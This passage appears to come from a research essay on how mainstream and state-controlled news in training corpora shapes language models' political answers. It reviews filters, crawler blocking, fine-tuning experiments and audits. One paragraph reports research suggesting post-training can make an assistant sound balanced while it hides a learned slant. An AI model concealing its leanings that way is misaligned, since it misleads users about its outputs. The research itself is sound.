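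The eight issues can also make a consensus look like a partisan position. Ceron and colleagues define "open foreign policy" as support for international cooperation, trade, alliances and global institutions, and count it as left-leaning. But the leaders of both main American parties supported military alliances and free trade for decades. If a model learned to favour NATO because nearly all official sources did, this method would classify that preference as left-leaning.

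### What counts as good text

Developers can't read billions of pages, so they use quality filters, programs that score each page to help decide whether to keep it. OpenAI trained GPT-3's filter to distinguish Wikipedia, books and a collection of popular web pages from a random sample of Common Crawl. Pages that looked more like the first group were more likely to be kept. Since the popular web pages included so much from the BBC, the New York Times and similar outlets, the filter measured quality partly by resemblance to mainstream news.

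Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description, using OpenWebText for the popular pages. They ran it on newspapers from 1,410 American high schools, which cover similar subjects but come from very different places. The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas. Each effect was modest. A doubling of local house prices, for instance, raised the average score by one percentage point, and the school and area characteristics together explained only 14 percent of the variation in scores between newspapers.

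Subject and style mattered more. Among opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about five points. When Gururangan and colleagues tried the filter on professional news sites, it gave reliable and unreliable outlets similar scores. So the filter gave higher scores to text that sounded like a newspaper, whether or not it was accurate. A critical outlet writing in the usual newspaper style would probably score well, but a soldier's first-person account of a war might not.

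Newer filters use different standards of good writing. For FineWeb-Edu, a selection from FineWeb, the developers had a Llama model rate pages for educational value and trained a smaller program to copy its ratings. Another popular filter, from the DCLM project, selects text that resembles a collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Olmo 3's filter was trained on chatbot conversations and on answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The Allen Institute then sorted pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, discarded the weakest and repeated some of the best up to seven times. It also gave extra weight to science and software, because small test models did better on benchmarks when trained on that mixture.

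These choices can change a corpus's political content even though they weren't about politics. Wettig and colleagues found that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters both increased the share of pages about politics. Both filters also favoured reference articles, tutorials, academic writing and question-and-answer forums. The reference article category covers text in an "objective and neutral style" from moderated platforms or reputable sources. An article that presents an official position as settled fits that description more easily than one that argues against the position.

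Filters based on chatbot conversations could also pass on bias from the chatbot rather than directly from the news. If GPT-4's answers tended to present official positions as fact, a filter that selects text resembling those answers might keep more text that does the same, and the next model would learn from it. I haven't seen this tested, but it would be fairly easy to do. Researchers could run the articles that D'Alonzo and Tegmark collected through several filters and compare how many pass from mainstream and critical outlets on the same topic.

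### Removing one government's view

Sometimes developers remove a political viewpoint deliberately. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, built TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company kept Russian state propaganda out of the training data. Tilde began with blacklists of websites that spread it, drawing on the work of bodies such as Latvia's media regulator, which restricts access to these sites.

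They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining text. They then used software to group the Russian-language documents into 200 clusters by vocabulary and deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

There are good reasons for the blacklists, since a state waging a war has an obvious motive to lie about it, and a model shouldn't repeat false claims merely because a government has published them thousands of times. But the second step selected documents by subject instead of by source or accuracy, so it would delete an exiled Russian journalist's investigation of the army along with the army's own statements. What TildeOpen learned about the war must then have come more heavily from other languages, including those of countries whose governments mostly agree about Russia. That agreement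 may well be justified, but the filter removes one official view and leaves the others, so we can't treat the filtered data as free of government influence. The benchmarks Bergmanis and colleagues used for the base model tested grammar, reading comprehension, knowledge and reasoning, so they don't show whether the filtering changed the model's political answers.

Such decisions matter more in languages with little online text. Li and colleagues found that state and public media supply 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages and 7.8 percent of the Belarusian pages in FineWeb's multilingual counterpart. Researchers have also found Chinese state-coordinated news in CulturaX, one of the corpora Tilde used.

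### Who blocks the crawlers, and who gets paid

Publishers have a say too. A website can post a file called robots.txt that tells automated crawlers which pages they may collect. Compliance is voluntary, but research that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obey it. In 2025 they collected these files from 3,668 news outlets and compared them with ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check:

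| Outlets | Share blocking OpenAI's training crawler |
|---|---|
| All | 34.2% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual accuracy | 55.4% |
| Low factual accuracy | 3.7% |

(Outlets were less likely to block the crawler that fetches pages when a user asks a question.)

Suppose a crawl collected 100 articles from neutral outlets, ten from left-leaning ones and ten from right-leaning ones. If blocking then removed articles at the rates in the table, about 42 neutral, eight left-leaning and ten right-leaning articles would remain. The neutral share would fall from 83 to 70 percent, but neutral outlets would still supply most of the news.

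FineWeb has changed in the same direction. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that outlets with high factual accuracy supplied 0.46 percent of its text in 2020 and 0.26 percent in 2025. Li and colleagues found a sharper change among pages from state and public media, where the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent by mid-2025. They attribute the last part of the rise, from late 2024, to independent broadcasters opting out of crawling. Their figures use 2025 labels for every year, and unlike the 2024 labels, these count the American government's Voice of America as controlled. With 2022 labels, the share rises from 33 to 82 percent.

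These ratings don't show that critical outlets are taking over, because "neutral" here means neither left nor right, and a left-right measure can't detect elite consensus. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also report growth in text from "hyperpartisan" sites, but they classify these sites by whether mainly Democrats or mainly Republicans shared their links on Twitter. Typical word pairs on the left-wing sites included "Grants" with "NIH" (the National Institutes of Health, which funds American medical research) and "Student" with "Yale", so some of these sites are evidently closer to universities than to the Canary.

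Blocking also has little effect on text that developers have already collected. More than a fifth of the text that FineWeb-Edu gathered before 2024 came from sites that had blocked Common Crawl by August 2025. Developers can still use those older pages, so models may lose mainstream coverage of recent events while keeping coverage of older ones, such as the Iraq war. And when a newspaper blocks a crawler, the crawler can still collect the same wire stories from other sites.

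Licensing probably raises the share of mainstream news in OpenAI's data above what the company could collect without paying, while blocking lowers that share in corpora that anyone can download. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that six large, established outlets (the Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, the Times of London, Bild, the Washington Post and Le Monde) admitted OpenAI's crawlers while blocking other crawlers, which they attribute to licensing agreements. Small critical outlets have less to sell, and companies have less reason to negotiate with them. The permissions don't show how much of these outlets' text OpenAI uses in pretraining.

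Some news may never have been in the open archives. *On the impact of publicly available news and information transfer* (2020) notes that its collection from Common Crawl's news archive had no articles from the Wall Street Journal, because the newspaper requires a subscription. Experiments on open corpora could therefore underestimate how much elite business news a commercial model was trained on.

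## Training experiments and the case of state-controlled news

Researchers need experiments to find out what a model learned from the news, because counting the articles in a corpus shows only what it could have learned. The usual method is continued pretraining, in which researchers train copies of an existing model on different collections of text and compare their answers to the same questions.

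### Early experiments

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) trained copies of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text of about the same size. Three contained left-wing, centrist or right-wing news, and three contained posts from left-wing, non-political or right-wing Reddit forums. Each copy was trained on one collection and then given the Political Compass test, which asks people whether they agree with 62 statements and converts their answers into an economic score (left to right) and a social score (liberal to authoritarian), both from −10 to 10.

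Left-leaning text generally moved the models left and right-leaning text moved them right. Most of the shifts were small, but RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-wing Reddit posts. News moved that score by 0.64 on average, about 3 percent of the scale, while Reddit moved it by 1.60. Feng and colleagues suggest that what a model learned in its original training is hard to undo. RoBERTa may also have had less to learn from additional news because its original training data included a large collection of news.

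The centrist news could have been useful for studying elite consensus, but the Political Compass can't detect that kind of bias.

Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023), in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, asked instead whether a model trained on an outlet's news would answer like that outlet's audience. They trained copies of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, on a week of coronavirus articles from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or NPR. They then gave each copy sentences based on questions from national surveys in the spring of 2020, such as one saying that closing most businesses was "[blank]" in order to address the outbreak. For each possible answer, such as "necessary", they calculated

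score = probability after training on the news / probability before

These scores correlated at 0.458 with the share of each outlet's audience that chose the answer. Probabilities from BERT without the extra training on news correlated at 0.274. Squaring these correlations shows that the scores from the models trained on news explain 21 percent of the variation in survey answers, compared with 8 percent for the original model.

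The news therefore taught the models something about public opinion, but perhaps not much about the differences between outlets. The original BERT gives the same probabilities whichever audience it is supposed to represent, so its correlation of 0.274 can only come from some answers being more popular than others with everyone. Part of the 0.458 could come from the same source. The correlation also doesn't show that the news persuaded anybody, since people choose outlets they agree with. (The scores did still help to predict opinion after Chu and colleagues allowed for each audience's age, education, race and gender.)

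The scoring method is useful for studying consensus because it compares each copy with the model before it was trained on the news. If all four outlets had made "necessary" twice as likely, all four scores would be 2. A method that only compared the outlets with one another would not have detected this shared change.

A more recent experiment shows that training text can have large political effects. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) made simulated users argue with language models for five turns and recorded how often the models accepted the users' arguments. Models accepted left-leaning users' arguments more often, even when left-leaning and right-leaning users defended the same position. For instance, a left-leaning user might oppose a tax increase because it would burden workers, and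 a right-leaning user might oppose it because it would extend the power of the state.

The team then trained models on articles about the same 52,304 subjects from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with its own model. Changing the training text could largely erase or even reverse the models' preference for left-leaning users. Matching the articles by subject makes this a much better comparison than training one model on left-wing text and another on right-wing text. But the texts were encyclopedias rather than newspapers, and the result is again a position on a left-right scale.

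### Chinese state media in the training data

The best evidence that control over the news can affect a language model comes from China, where the government tells newspapers to print particular articles, which researchers can often identify. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) describes six linked studies that trace this text from the web to the answers of commercial chatbots.

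They began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contained 530,694 articles, published in both party and commercial newspapers, that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They then looked for the same wording in the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a corpus built from Common Crawl. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles. Two assistants read a sample of pairs just above the threshold and judged that 86 and 95 percent of them involved copying, from each other or from a common source.

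The first study found 3.1 million matches, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents. Between 3 and 24 percent of the documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions matched, while documents about football and the weather matched at close to the overall rate.

The matches outnumbered documents from the Chinese Wikipedia site by about 41 to 1. This comparison is lopsided because it counts official text found anywhere in the corpus but Wikipedia's text only on its own site. When the researchers searched the whole corpus for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, the ratio was about 12 to 1.

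Only 12 percent of the matches came from known government or news sites. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer. Most matching pages shared some passages with an official article rather than reprinting all of it, probably because standard government phrases had spread across the Chinese internet. A blacklist of propaganda sites like the one Tilde used would therefore miss most of this text. (A match doesn't prove that the page agreed with the government, since a critic who quoted a slogan at length could also match.)

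Outsiders can't search the training data of OpenAI or Anthropic, so the second study tested whether their models had memorised official phrases. Waight and colleagues selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were especially typical of state-coordinated articles. Many were strings of slogans such as the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Two Upholds". They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether it continued with something close to the real ending. The models did so for 3 to almost 10 percent of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX.

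To test whether official phrases are just easier to guess, Waight and colleagues looked at how each ten-word opening continued in a sample of CulturaX. The official openings had more varied endings than the ordinary ones, so the models had very probably seen official text in training. But the researchers chose the phrases most likely to be memorised, so these percentages don't show how much state media the models were trained on or whether it influenced the opinions they express.

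### What scripted news does to a model

The third study is the most important one for the question of inheritance, because it changed the training text. Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, which had seen very little Chinese. They gave separate copies further training on three kinds of Chinese text:

- newspaper articles that the government had scripted
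- articles from state-controlled newspapers that it had not scripted, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
- general web documents from CulturaX, matched by length, from which they had removed anything resembling state-coordinated media

The researchers saved a version of each copy after every 6,400 examples, up to 64,000, and gave every version the same short post-training in English so it could answer questions. Each version then answered 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from the original Llama 2, which had received only the post-training, and chose the one more favourable to China. If the extra text had made no difference, GPT-4o would have chosen the newly trained copy's answer about 50 percent of the time.

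After only 6,400 scripted articles, the copy won almost 80 percent of the time. Each example was at most 512 tokens long, so this took no more than about 3.3 million tokens, a tiny amount by the standards of pretraining. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. Waight and colleagues give the answers to one question as an illustration:

| Extra training | Is China an autocracy? |
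|---|---|
| None | Yes, the central government holds power |
| General Chinese web text | Yes, and the Communist Party leads the government |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, it has a hybrid political system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democratic country |

The answers didn't always fit this pattern. Asked whether Chinese local elections were fair, the copy trained on unscripted news answered that they were, but that candidates needed government approval. The copy trained on general web text answered that they were fair, without that qualification, and described China as having a multi-party system.

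The two comparison collections make the experiment much more convincing. With scripted news alone, the change could have come from training on any Chinese text, or on any text about Chinese politics. The matched newspaper articles largely rule out these explanations, but they were matched only by broad categories such as business or local politics, so the scripted articles could still have covered different events within each category.

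A win rate also measures how often an answer is more favourable, not by how much. A model whose answers all became slightly more favourable to China would have a win rate of 100 percent. The researchers therefore also had GPT-4o rate each answer individually, and scripted news again had the largest effect. They replicated the result with a newer model, Llama 3.1. But their margins of error reflect only the choice of questions, not how much the results would vary if someone repeated the training with the same text.

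One of the paper's referees objected that companies don't train their models this way. Commercial corpora mix official text with neutral and critical text, whereas Llama 2 was given concentrated propaganda near the end of its training, when new text probably has more influence. Waight and colleagues replied that post-training came after the propaganda, and that official text makes up quite a large share of the text about Chinese leaders in CulturaX. They accept the main point, though, and describe the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism. It shows that scripted news can change a model's answers, but it doesn't measure how much scripted news has changed ChatGPT's.

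Training on simplified Chinese influenced answers in Chinese the most, followed by answers in Japanese and then Korean, which share fewer written characters with it. The effect on English answers was smaller. This difference between languages gave the researchers a way to look for the same influence in commercial models, which they couldn't retrain.

### Asking in Chinese and in English

In their fourth study, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that each pair was in a single language, and nine research assistants chose the answer that was more favourable to its subject without knowing which language it had come from. On questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 percent of the time. On questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8 percent, about what guessing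 would produce. The researchers had registered this design in advance, so they couldn't have picked the questions after seeing which ones worked.

The researchers repeated the test on more models, using a language model as the judge. The judge rated the Chinese-language answer about China as more favourable in 68.8 percent of cases for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. Each company's larger model showed the larger gap, so scale didn't remove the problem. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, but the researchers say they found the same pattern in the newest models available when the paper came out. Several of the models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, as one might expect if they had learned from media that treat both countries as friends.

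The fifth study used questions from real users instead of the researchers' own. It took 822 prompts mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. In a wider sample of political conversations in Chinese, half of the users asked ChatGPT to write something, often a school essay or a document for work, and only 30 percent wanted information or opinions. Any slant in the answers could therefore end up in text that other people read, and perhaps in the training data of later models.

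A difference between languages could have causes other than state media. Chinese speakers may think better of their government, or avoid criticising it in public, and a model trained on their writing would learn this. But censorship also affects what people write, so popular opinion is hard to separate from state control. The third study helps separate the two because scripted news had a larger effect than other Chinese text.

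### Thirty-seven countries

If media control is the cause, the same effect should appear in other countries. The sixth study covered 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Poland and Finland, that are each home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of their national language. This rule excludes English, Spanish and Arabic, whose text comes from many countries with different media. Waight and colleagues asked four models from OpenAI and Anthropic about each country's leaders, institutions and political system, both in its own language and in English. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, an annual ranking by Reporters Without Borders.

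In general, the less free a country's media were, the more often its own language produced the more favourable answer. For countries with the freest media, including Norway, Denmark and Sweden, the country's language was no more likely than English to do so. It produced the more favourable answer close to 50 percent of the time with the Claude models and somewhat less often with the GPT models.

Countries with little press freedom differ from Norway in many other ways, and 37 countries are too few to control for all of these differences. Several checks make the result more believable, though. The researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages and generally didn't find the same pattern, so the models' answers weren't just more positive in languages like Turkmen or Vietnamese. They also got similar results with five other measures of censorship and media freedom.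 The pattern was weaker for questions about individual leaders, probably because the models, especially Claude, avoided judging them.

### Would a free press have the same effect?

Waight and colleagues think other powerful institutions could influence models in the same way. They expect the effect to be strongest when an institution produces a large amount of text on a subject, when it repeats key ideas in consistent wording, and when the text is in a language that is rare in the training data and spoken mostly in one country.

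American news on war or trade could meet the first two conditions. Wire stories and copied press releases can spread official wording well beyond the institution that wrote it. The Chinese results suggest that a model could pick up such wording from sites with no connection to the government. Training on the unscripted Chinese newspapers also made Llama 2's answers more favourable, so a script isn't strictly necessary. But these newspapers worked under censorship, so they are poor stand-ins for the New York Times.

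English doesn't meet the third condition. It is the most common language in most corpora, and people all over the world write it, including many who dislike the American government. The web has plenty of critics of a war, even if few of them appear on the front page. American editors also aren't sent a script. Under the propaganda model, similar pressures lead different newspapers to similar assumptions, but each reporter still chooses the words, which would presumably give a language model fewer exact repetitions to learn from.

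Post-training could also weaken the effect more in English. The Llama 2 copies learned to answer questions from examples that were mostly in English, but the test questions were in Chinese. When Waight and colleagues translated the examples into Chinese, the influence of the scripted news shrank. American news and the post-training of American chatbots are both mostly in English, so the Chinese experiment may overstate how much of the effect would survive post-training.

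The Scandinavian results seem to be the best evidence that free media don't pass on deference to power, but they only count against a crude version of the worry, in which every press makes models flatter its own government. The questions covered topics such as whether a country's institutions were corrupt and whether its leaders were good. Politicians in free countries argue about these things constantly, so they belong in what Hallin calls the sphere of legitimate controversy. A Norwegian newspaper could harshly criticize the prime minister and still take for granted that Norway should belong to NATO, as most of the country's main parties do. Models could learn both the criticism and the assumption, and the sixth study would record only the criticism.

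### The English yardstick

The studies of commercial models have another limit, which matters even more for elite consensus. They measure each answer against one in English. Suppose a perfectly fair answer about some policy would score n for favourability. News in the local language adds a to the score, and news in English adds b. The comparison then gives

(n + a) − (n + b) = a − b

If Norwegian and English news both make a model 20 points too favourable to NATO, the gap is 20 − 20 = 0, and the answers look unbiased. If Turkish news adds 30 points, the gap is 10, and only the Turkish answer looks biased. The design can't reveal a consensus that is built into English text, because it treats English as the neutral point. (Waight and colleagues counted which answer was more favourable rather than subtracting scores, but the problem is the same.)

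Comparing Chinese and English answers also can't show which language's answers have shifted. American politicians of both parties have become hostile to China, and American news may reflect that. Chinese answers that are more favourable than English ones could therefore come from Chinese propaganda, an American consensus, or both. The Llama 2 experiment shows that the propaganda explanation is plausible, but nobody ran the equivalent experiment with American news. One referee noticed that GPT-4o was also more favourable to the United States in Chinese than in English. The researchers replied that GPT-4o might be more favourable about all politics when answering in Chinese, so they preferred to compare countries.

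The researchers repeated the sixth study on 30 percent of the questions, with Spanish and Chinese replacing English as the comparison language. The results stayed much the same, except for Claude Sonnet when the comparison language was Chinese. This is good evidence that the link with press freedom doesn't come from a peculiarity of English. It doesn't solve the problem of consensus, because models seem to rely partly on English internally even when they answer in other languages. If a model had learned an assumption from English news, that assumption could also appear in its Spanish and Chinese answers, and the comparison would cancel it out.

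A smaller study in the same paper avoids this problem by checking models' answers against an outside record, each country's official vaccine schedule. Waight and colleagues asked three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, at what age children should receive particular vaccine doses. Among countries whose schedules differed from the American one, models were more likely to give the local schedule if most speakers of the language lived in that country. They estimate that GPT-4o would give the local schedule about 8 percent of the time if 60 percent of the language's speakers lived in the country, and 17 percent of the time if 98 percent did. They take this as a sign that health ministries can influence models in the same way as state media.

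But the most common answer in every language was the American schedule. Even for doses where the local recommendation differed, the models gave the American age 51 to 69 percent of the time. This is the closest thing in the paper to an English-language consensus, and the researchers could detect it only because they had official schedules to check against. If they had compared just the Croatian answers with the English ones, they would often have found agreement. Vaccine schedules come from health authorities rather than newspapers, and the American schedule isn't wrong just because it is American. The result shows that one country's official position can become a model's default elsewhere, but it doesn't show that news coverage was the cause.

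### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have run an English version of the Llama 2 experiment, with mainstream and critical outlets in place of scripted and unscripted newspapers. Researchers would further train one copy of a model on mainstream news and other copies on critical news from the left and from the right, matching the articles by topic and date. They would then test whether the copies' answers reflected different assumptions.

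A mainstream-news version of the experiment would be harder to interpret than the Chinese one. Llama 2 had been trained on almost no Chinese state media, so Waight and colleagues could watch the effect appear, but every large English model has already been trained on a great deal of mainstream news. Suppose a model omits the main objections to a war in 70 percent of its answers, and that this rises to 71 percent after further training on mainstream news but falls to 45 percent after training on critical news. The one-point rise might mean that mainstream news has hardly any effect, or that the model's original training had already produced nearly all of the effect.

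One solution is to use events that happened after the model's original training ended. BERT was trained before COVID-19, so Chu and colleagues could attribute its new answers about the pandemic to the articles they gave it. Assumptions from earlier training could still affect a model's answers about a new war, but the model couldn't already have learned how newspapers covered that war. Another solution is to train small models from scratch, with and without mainstream news. Waight and colleagues rejected training large models this way because of the cost, but AI developers routinely train small ones to compare mixtures of data.

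The experiment would also need a copy of the model trained on the same amount of non-political text. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one model to prefer sports teams from the American coasts and another to prefer teams from the South. Terry expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Instead, both models' political answers moved well away from the original model's, usually in similar directions and with no clear liberal or conservative lean. A researcher who compared a news-trained model only with the original could therefore attribute to the news a change that almost any extra training would have caused.

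The articles should match in genre and length as well as topic and date, or the copy of the model trained on essays from critical outlets might just learn to argue more. Ideally, each pair of articles would cover the same event, which would avoid the loose matching in the Chinese experiment. This would leave fewer articles to train on, because small outlets don't cover everything, but a few thousand were enough to change Llama 2's answers.

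Researchers should test each copy before and after post-training, since studies disagree about which stage matters more. Ceron and colleagues found that a base model's policy positions matched its training data before any post-training. By contrast, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares base models with their assistant versions in three families, Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and attributes their partisan pattern mainly to post-training. Both findings may be right, because they concern different models and measures, but neither study measured elite consensus.

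Post-training might also hide what a model has learned without removing it. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), researchers artificially pushed a model's internal activity in partisan directions. The base model's text on political subjects became partisan, while the assistant version's descriptions stayed balanced. The partisan score of the internal activity rose by the same amount in both versions, but the method's arithmetic guarantees this, so the finding is the difference in the text. An assistant that has learned to sound balanced might hide a partisan slant quite well. It might hide an elite consensus less well, because a balanced description of both parties' views can still leave out everyone else's.

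Finally, the amount of news has to be realistic, since news is only a small part of recent open corpora. Researchers could mix the articles into ordinary web text at several concentrations, from a few percent to 100 percent, and find the concentration at which the model's answers begin to change. If mainstream news has an effect only when it is the only training text, it probably isn't why a commercial chatbot repeats the official line.

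## Audits of model answers: what they reveal about shared assumptions

In an audit, researchers ask a model a planned set of questions and score the answers. Outsiders can do this with ChatGPT even though they can't retrain it on different newspapers. Recent political audits usually find a lean to the left.

### What left-right audits can detect

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, applied Gentzkow and Shapiro's approach to 20 chatbots and six base models. The report, which the conservative Manhattan Institute published, uses speeches in Congress from 2010 to 2022 to find 1,000 two-word phrases typical of each party, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "southern border" for Republicans. Rozado asked each model for policy recommendations on 27 topics and for comments on 290 public figures, then calculated

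score = distance from Democrats − distance from Republicans

Each distance is a Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the model and the party differ in how often they use the phrases, and is zero if the frequencies are identical. A negative score means the model writes more like a Democrat. All 20 chatbots scored below zero. The base models did too, but by much less. When Rozado scored a million news articles from 48 outlets in the same way, the results correlated at 0.80 with published ratings of the outlets' politics, so the method seems to work well for measuring partisan slant.

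As with Gentzkow and Shapiro's measure, a position that both parties share can't affect the score. Adding a shared phrase to the list wouldn't help, because it would contribute the same amount to both distances and the subtraction would cancel it. Rozado also dropped every phrase that wasn't among the 200,000 most common in a sample of New York Times articles. This sensibly removes congressional jargon, but a phrase then counts only if one party favours it and the Times uses it reasonably often, so vocabulary found mainly in critical outlets is unlikely to be counted.

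Rozado tried three other methods. GPT-4o mini labelled the policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. The centrist label would presumably cover both proposals that the two parties support and compromises between them. Political quizzes put the chatbots left of centre. GPT-4o mini also rated how positively the chatbots wrote about public figures, and they wrote more positively about those on the left. A chatbot that flattered every senator equally would show no gap between the parties, but its average rating across both would be high, so these data could provide some evidence of deference to politicians in general.

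Ordinary users can also judge slant. In one survey, 10,007 Americans compared pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, making 180,126 judgments in all. They saw nearly all the models as left-leaning, as did many of the Democrats among them. Instructing the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, apparently because the answers then contained more ambivalent words.

These ratings measure the slant people notice, which matters for public trust. They are much less useful for finding shared assumptions, because a Democrat and a Republican who both accept an assumption have no reason to report it as slant. Ambivalent wording could even make a shared assumption harder to see. For example, an answer that says experts disagree about the cost of a war sounds balanced but may still assume that the war is defensive.

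Parliamentary motions offer a bigger set of questions. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. They showed the models only the action each motion proposed, without the arguments for it. They then fitted a formula that predicts a party's position in expert surveys from its votes, and applied it to the models' votes. Most models came out on the centre-left.

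A motion that every party supports doesn't distinguish the parties, so it doesn't affect where the formula places a model. The votes themselves are more promising, because researchers could pick out the motions on which nearly all parties agreed, count how often each model sided with the parties, and compare the parties' and models' positions with opinion polls. This would directly measure agreement with a political consensus, but not whether the consensus was right.

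The existing results offer weak evidence that models don't just follow whoever governs. Labour and the Conservatives led all of Norway's governments in the years covered, but the models agreed most with the far-left Red party, the Socialist Left and the Greens. They agreed only moderately with Labour and very little with the Conservatives. The voting task itself could partly explain this pattern. If a small opposition party votes for 70 percent of motions and a governing party votes for 40 percent, a model with no political leanings that always answered "for" would agree with the opposition party 70 percent of the time and with the governing party 40 percent.

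A second experiment by Chen and colleagues deals with this problem rather well. They kept each motion the same and changed only the party named as its proposer. If a model supports 60 of 100 motions when no party is named and 50 when the same motions are attributed to a particular party, its bias towards that party is −10 points. Right-wing and far-right parties received the clearest negative scores, especially from GPT-4o mini. Most of the models were small or old, so the numbers may not apply to current chatbots, but the design would suit a study of elite consensus. For instance, researchers could attribute the same proposal to a foreign ministry and to a peace group and see whether the model's support changed.

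### Questions that go beyond the parties

Researchers disagree about whether larger models lean further left. *Large Means Left* (2025) uses statements from a voting-advice website to compare models with German parties, and finds that the larger models lean further left. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, put American survey questions to 43 models and found no clear effect of size. Their audit is more interesting for its topics, several of which divide the American parties less sharply.

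On the four most divisive topics, such as abortion and immigration, they classed each answer as pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or neutral, and calculated

score = (D − R) / N × (1 − entropy / 1.58)

D and R are the numbers of pro-Democratic and pro-Republican answers, and N is the total. Entropy measures how scattered the answers are, from 0 if all are the same to 1.58 if they are evenly split among the three classes. If eight of ten answers are pro-Democratic and two are neutral, the first part is 0.8, the entropy is 0.72, and the score is 0.44. The average score across models was 0.23. A score of zero could mean that all ten answers were neutral or that five favored each party.

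Foreign policy was one of the less divisive topics. Peng and colleagues scored support for humanitarian or military intervention in foreign crises on a five-point scale. The average was 3.41, and models ranged from 1.86 to 5.00. A model can score high without siding with either party, so the scale can detect a view that both parties share. But Peng and colleagues compared the models with one another, and 3.41 is hard to interpret without an outside comparison. Most of the questions came from a national survey, so the obvious next step would be to compare the models with the public, and ideally with officials too.

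They also describe a high score as "engagement", and group models with low scores on foreign policy and climate change under "Low Engagement on Global Issues". This seems like a mistake, because someone who opposes sending troops abroad may care a great deal about foreign policy. The label implies that supporting intervention is the normal way to show concern, which is the kind of assumption an audit ought to test rather than build in.

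The main American parties also agree on much about economic systems. Kennedy, Imani and colleagues (2025), in *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, had eight small models write articles for 1,048 economic headlines, some from a socialist perspective and some from a capitalist one. Each model then chose between its own articles without being told which perspective each took. The researchers did the same with Democratic and Republican articles on 1,000 political topics.

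| Model | Chose the Democratic article | Chose the socialist article |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 76% | 49% |
| GLM-4 (Zhipu) | 74% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 (Google) | 67% | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | 59% | 67% |
| Ministral (Mistral) | 59% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 54% | 47% |
| DeepSeek R1, small version | 54% | 48% |
| Command R7B (Cohere) | 52% | 45% |

All eight models chose the Democratic article more often than the Republican one, but only three chose the socialist article more often than the capitalist one. The contrast is most striking in Phi-4, which had a strong preference between the parties and practically none between the economic systems (49 percent, well within what chance would produce with about a thousand headlines). A left lean on party politics evidently doesn't have to extend to who should own companies. We would expect this from Bennett's account of the liberal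 press, in which journalists' liberalism stays within the range of official debate.

That is far from showing that the models absorbed a consensus about capitalism. A model may write better capitalist articles than socialist ones, and Kennedy and colleagues didn't examine the reasons for its choices. They also offered the models a third article with no stated perspective, which the models chose between 27 and 40 percent of the time on economic headlines. Such an article might take private ownership for granted. Having people check the "neutral" articles for such premises would be more informative than recording which article the model chooses.

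### Comparing models with journalists

If a model has picked up the outlook of mainstream news, we might expect it to answer questions about journalism as mainstream journalists do. In *Going with the Mainstream*, Kang, Vos and colleagues (2026) tested this by putting 39 questions from the international Worlds of Journalism Study survey to GPT-4o. The questions covered the role of journalists, the nature of truth and ethical dilemmas. The researchers compared the model's answers with those of 3,677 journalists in the United States, Britain and Germany. The survey data weren't public, so GPT-4o is very unlikely to have memorised them.

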